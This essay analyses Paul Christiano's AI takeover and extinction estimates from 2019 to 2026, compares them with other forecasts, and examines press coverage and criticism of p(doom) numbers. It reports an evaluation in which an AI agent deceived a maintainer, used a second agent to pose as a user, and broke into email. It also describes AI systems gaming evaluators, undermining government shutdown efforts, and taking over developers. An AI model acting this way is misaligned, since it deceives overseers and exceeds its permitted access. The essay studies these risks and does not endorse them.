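Another reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit. He replied that his predictions had little to do with any research then under way. They depended more on whether systems would learn to behave well in training as a means to some other goal, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI systems would do for people before those systems could take over.

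### How much weight the numbers can bear

Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure. On different days he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing without learning anything new. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was related to his day job. He didn't recommend deferring to that number, and he definitely didn't recommend deferring to the others.

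The difference between 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death is therefore not meaningful. The 10% figure from 2019 and the 22% figure from 2023 also don't show that Christiano became more pessimistic, because the first is an expected loss of the future's value and the second is the probability of takeover. If takeover by human-built AI would destroy nearly all of that value, a 15% chance of it implies an expected loss of a little under 15%, which is well within the range he gave Filan in 2021.

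One commenter gave similar estimates, including 24% for takeover, and suggested that the similarity mostly reflected how uninformative such numbers are. The commenter also put a 33% chance on events that wouldn't fit any of the categories very well. Christiano replied that his numbers added little beyond quantifying his basic stance that takeover could really happen, and that the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover.

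Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on numbers like these. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics. There is no similar record or reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after AI experts and specialist forecasters had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%.

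A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to validate their estimate of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a number below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse than one who always gave the true probability. This doesn't show that the risk from AI is tiny, but if it is, a forecaster could exaggerate it enormously and still have an excellent record.

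They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and Christiano offered his only to communicate what he believed. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

The objection came up again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public takes such a number as an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such an event. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, made similar complaints.

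According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, while people outside take it as a safety alarm. The article also puts Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". These are different outcomes, and Christiano's figures for mass death and a ruined future differ by more than a factor of two.

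Even a very small probability can seem decisive when multiplied by enough lives. The mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. In a similar calculation in 2019, Christiano estimated that good preparation might cut the expected loss of the future's value from 10% to 5%, and that one extra person might achieve a thousandth of that reduction, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such multiplication can turn an unsupported 1% estimate into a case for drastic policies. The size of the reduction is also a guess, and is probably harder to estimate than the risk itself.

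The forecaster Molly Hickman replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer than phrases like "very unlikely". She imagined someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance.

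Those numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's starting figure. I think the mistake helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "very unlikely" each time.

Hickman also pointed out that forecasts can be tracked as evidence comes in. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion came thirteen days later. Nobody will be able to score Christiano's 46% that way, but some of the beliefs behind it are easier to test. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that he would learn a lot from seeing whether AI systems, despite modest efforts to prevent it, behave nicely in order to betray people later, and whether they exploit knowledge that simple overseers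 lack.

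## Takeover as a category since 2023, and Christiano's 2026 figures

### Other people's estimates

Since 2023, several researchers have treated the chance of an AI takeover and the number of people it would kill as separate questions. In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the chance of a takeover by 2040 was "around 35 or 40%". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked him to count anything that people would call a takeover if they were still around to recognise it.

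Greenblatt (2025) had already shown in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* how much such a number depends on effort. His estimates ranged from 7% under the most demanding plan to 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Christiano had made a similar comparison in 2023.

Greenblatt's account of how a takeover might happen is also close to Christiano's. In it, developers train against the cheating they catch and unknowingly reinforce the cheating they miss. When one system tries to take over, the others judge it a good time to join in. Patel doubted that AI systems from rival companies would join in, and he expected smaller disasters to make people stop first.

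Greenblatt answered that developers train new models partly on data from older ones, so models can share hidden traits. His example was a Google DeepMind model that kept producing despairing text about its own failures. Researchers traced the trait to data used early in training, and it survived after they removed every example that looked like despair. This supports the idea that flaws can spread between generations of one company's models, but it is weaker evidence about models from different companies.

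Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats how many people would die as a separate question from whether a takeover happens. It predicts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It also suggests that whether the expected death toll is 25% or 90% shouldn't much affect what people do now, which is roughly what Christiano thought in 2023.

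*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the category to compare AI systems seizing power with a person or small group using AI to seize it. It argues that human takeover could be worse, because people fall far short of their own moral standards and current models are more patient and honest than people. It concedes that future systems may be less nice, since more of their training will aim at economic output. In Christiano's 2023 breakdown, a permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI would count among the other ways of ruining the future, not in the 22% for AI takeover.

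It is hard to credit Christiano with making this category standard. Forethought introduces AI takeover simply as something that worries "some" people, and Patel used the word "takeover" in his question to Greenblatt without explaining it. Several people had also reached the idea by other routes. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, described the scenario *AI 2027* as a forecast of AI takeover by 2030, and said that about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, and Cotra had both used the word "takeover" before Christiano did. Carlsmith wrote about "power-seeking", which a reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* found clearer than "influence-seeking", the term in Christiano's essay.

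The best evidence for Christiano's influence comes from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, which describes his 2023 post as "frequently cited in AI safety discussions". But the wiki describes the post mainly as a source of numbers, and someone can quote the 22% estimate without having learned from him to treat takeover as a category.

Others still ask only about extinction. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls human extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. A separate estimate for takeover adds little if you think almost every takeover kills everyone. The article also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within 20 years at 10% and the chance of "the existential threat" at more than 50%. Those may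 be different events, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

### What Christiano said between September and November 2026

In his 9 September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were all-things-considered estimates, and he said he had no model that could make them precise or stable. They imply that most of the three-year risk comes after the first year, with an average of about 6% in each of the following two years.

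The statement makes the same distinction between loss of control and death, though it doesn't use the word "takeover". Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and said most people *could* die if that happened.

In October, Christiano told reporters that there was "a real chance" of very dangerous systems within about six to 18 months. Scott (2026), in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, reports that he meant systems that humanity would struggle to defeat if they wanted to escape or fight human control. The forecast covers what these systems could do but not whether they would want to do it, so it doesn't give a probability of takeover.

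He discussed takeover again in Toronto at the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* lists three evenings, from 9 to 11 November, on alignment, control of self-improving AI, and governance. On the first evening, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he said, the risk over those three years would be "something like a coin flip". He didn't expect them to go quite that fast, but thought the risk would still be "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses. He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, although much of the risk came later.

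In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, Christiano described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down.

### The 2026 definition and the 2019 stories

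The first lecture defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. Under this definition, anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes the definition at length in *Driverless*.

This definition applies even if nobody dies. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep the environment habitable, but he considered the end of human self-determination terrible even if everyone survived. The comparison with the military also makes it harder to repeat Vox's 2019 misreading.

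The definition depends on whether anyone can still stop the systems, and doesn't require them to have seized power openly. The scenario in Part I of the 2019 essay would therefore count as a takeover once the systems pursuing bad measures had become too powerful for anyone to correct. A small group ruling through obedient AI wouldn't count, since its members could still order the systems to stop. Most people would be just as powerless in both cases, so Forethought's separate category of human takeover is useful.

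The explanation of why AI systems might want control has changed little since 2019. According to Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026), Hinton and Christiano stressed in Toronto that training rewards a system for scoring well, which isn't the same as teaching it to help. Christiano gave the example of a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence, had a second agent pose as an ordinary user who supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was pursuing a narrow task, so this is evidence that systems will deceive people who obstruct them, but not that they want lasting power.

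Human oversight is as fragile in these lectures as in the 2019 essay. In the third lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can tell when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in the second lecture he described how they might undermine a government's response. A system could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was the problem or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. This confusion could delay an emergency response, much as honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong delayed reform for many years in the 2019 essay.

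The setting and the speed have changed much more. The 2019 stories take place after AI has spread through police forces, armies and businesses. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the newer scenario, in which AI agents inside a developer gain control of the company, copy themselves elsewhere and eventually overpower the government. Automated AI research makes the systems more capable while people are still trying to understand them. Christiano said progress from moderate effects to superhuman AI could take only a few months.

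Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the 2026 scenario is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. That seems right about the motives and the failures of oversight. But the timing matters more than Mowshowitz allows, because it means failure would probably happen inside a company rather than across a whole society. That is closer to the stereotype Christiano set aside in 2019. The 2026 scenario still has many systems acting together, but it leaves far less time for the slow failure in Part I.

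The 2026 argument also adds the risk that a rival steals a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, just as its developer decides to slow down. The 2019 essay mentions countries that fall behind if they restrict AI, but it doesn't discuss theft.

### What changed his view, and the pause he wants

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to two recent developments: the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities.

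Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

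That "if" matters a great deal, because a doubling shows that AI is already helping with research but doesn't show that each improvement will produce a larger one. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up is modest. Christiano said in September that the evidence on this feedback loop was very uncertain.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents Christiano's November predictions as a reaction to the METR report, which came out four days before the first lecture. The report can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano had already called the risk acute in September. In Toronto he said that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, and that the field had seen roughly what he would expect shortly before something really bad happened.

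Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. Any improvements could therefore soon help a rival, which could carry on even if the original developer later found its models too dangerous and paused. He thought fixing the security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12 months.

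In the third lecture, he made a broader case for slowing down immediately, "until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later." By this he meant not training bigger, smarter models, rather than giving up AI. He said that one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation was an adversary getting important technology before the United States decided that further development was unsafe. Policymakers would then have to choose between carrying on with development they thought dangerous and stopping while another country continued.

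The argument depends on how close rivals already are. If they can make the same advances without stealing anything, better security will do less to make a later pause possible, and the leading companies will lose some of their lead while they wait for it. Christiano accepted that few people share his view, but he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

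More time would be useful because nobody has a reliable way to control superintelligence. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of working on superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the period of rapid progress. People would then have to rely on those systems before knowing how far to trust them.

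### Comparing the figures

The main figures since 2023 answer different questions:

| Date | Outcome | Time window | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover, including by AI that AI systems build | No calendar limit | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
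| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | AI built as fast as possible | About 50% |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | No slowing down | About one in three |

In date order, the most quoted of these figures are 22%, 15%, 50% and 10%. The 50% is conditional on reckless speed and covers three years, while the 10% covers one year and allows for the chance that developers slow down. The rise from 15% to 50% in two months and the fall to 10% a week later are therefore not changes in a single estimate.

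The fairest comparison is between the two one-year figures, 4% in September and something nearer 10% than 1% in November. Even here the increase isn't certain, because 4% is itself nearer 10% than 1% when compared by ratio (10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%). Christiano's estimate probably rose, since he said that the danger had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", but it isn't clear from his wording by how much.

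The two 15% estimates also aren't directly comparable. The 2023 estimate was for takeover at any time by AI that humans build, while the September 2026 estimate was for loss of control within three years. If he means roughly the same event in both, he now thinks much more of the danger is close. His estimate for all time could be the same as before or far higher, because the 2026 figure leaves out everything after 2029.

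Christiano's 2026 coin-flip estimate, which assumes building as fast as possible, is comparable to his 2023 figure of 50% for takeover by human-built AI if nobody made any effort to avoid it. The conditions aren't quite the same, but the two figures are closer in kind to each other than either is to an all-things-considered estimate. The clearest change is again the deadline, since the 2023 figure had none and the 2026 figure covers three years.

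Dividing the 10% chance of takeover by the one-in-three chance of superintelligence doesn't give the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, because only the one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down. Christiano put takeover at "significantly more than" 10% if nobody slows down. If that meant 20%, for example, the division would give 60% instead of 30%. Even then, the result would be valid only if takeover required superintelligence and happened within the same year, and superintelligence that arrived in month eleven might not take over until month fourteen.

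### Errors and criticism in the press

The Futurism article *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) wrongly credits Christiano with a 20% estimate. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes it to a social media post by Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. Shlegeris was estimating the chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year. This is broader than takeover because it includes collateral damage such as major wars, as well as death and enslavement. Wilkins also applies the coin flip to "the next year or so", but Christiano gave it for three years and only for the fastest kind of development.

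EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) distinguishes the time windows and conditions of Christiano's estimates, but it links to another researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will kill humanity as "a separate estimate of AI takeover risk". Even a careful article can therefore conflate takeover with extinction.

Christiano's most quoted line from Toronto was that, for most people in the room, the most likely reason they would die was "an AI accident". In Wells's subheading, this became a claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". But AI could be the most likely single cause of death at well under 50%, because heart disease, cancer and all other causes share the remaining probability.

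Dellinger notes that some of the researchers giving these warnings work for nonprofits that need to raise money, which is easier when the problem seems urgent, though he thinks it would be too cynical to consider only that. The incentive is a reason to check the evidence independently, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Developers selling AI also have an incentive to play the danger down.

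Both Dellinger and Wilkins ask why someone who believes this would sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano answered in September that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee to help oversee the company's risk management. He thought that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require domestic and international coordination, but that developers could already improve safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about the dangers.

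He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results." In his interview with Patel, Christiano called for a pause in algorithmic work that would apply to OpenAI itself, which is something specific outsiders can look for. He was speaking as a private citizen and didn't say whether anyone else on OpenAI's board supported a pause.
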